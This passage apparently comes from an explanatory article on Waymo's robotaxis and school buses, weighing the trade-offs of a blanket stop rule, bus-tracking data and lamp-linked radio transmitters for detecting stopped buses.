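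A rule to wait for every stopped school bus would cause more false stops, because buses also stop at red lights, in traffic jams and outside schools, where they may park for an hour. A car that waited each time could block a street. The rule would need an exception for a bus that is clearly parked, such as one with nobody in the driver's seat, but each exception adds a judgement that the software can get wrong. The rule would also have to take priority over getting out of other vehicles' way, or the original fault could return.

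### Bus locations and radio signals

Waymo could avoid many encounters with school buses if it knew where they were. Koopman notes that Austin's school district has apparently had a bus-tracking app since 2016 and that school districts publish their stops with estimated times. A car could take a parallel street at 7:50 a.m. if a bus was due on the main road at 7:55. The detour would usually add only a few minutes to a trip, which is far less disruptive than pausing service for eight hours a day.

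Timetables are unreliable when buses run late, so live tracking would be better. But a tracker that updates every 30 seconds can be wrong by 400 metres for a bus travelling at 30 mph. That is accurate enough to choose a route but not to decide when to stop, and a bus's position does not show whether its red lamps are on. Districts may also be reluctant to give a company the live locations of buses full of children.

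Location data could also help measure the failure rate. An investigator could count encounters by comparing the buses' recorded movements with those of Waymo's cars. Because this method doesn't rely on the cars' perception, the count would include buses that the cars had failed to recognise.

A radio transmitter wired to the bus's lamps could signal to nearby cars that the red lamps were on. The message would get through even in glare or when a lorry blocked the cameras' view. Cars would need a way to verify the message, or anyone with a transmitter could stop traffic. Fitting every school bus with a transmitter would also take years, so a car could never treat the absence of a message as permission to pass. The transmitter would not have helped the cars that correctly identified the lamps and stopped, but then drove on to get out of another vehicle's way.
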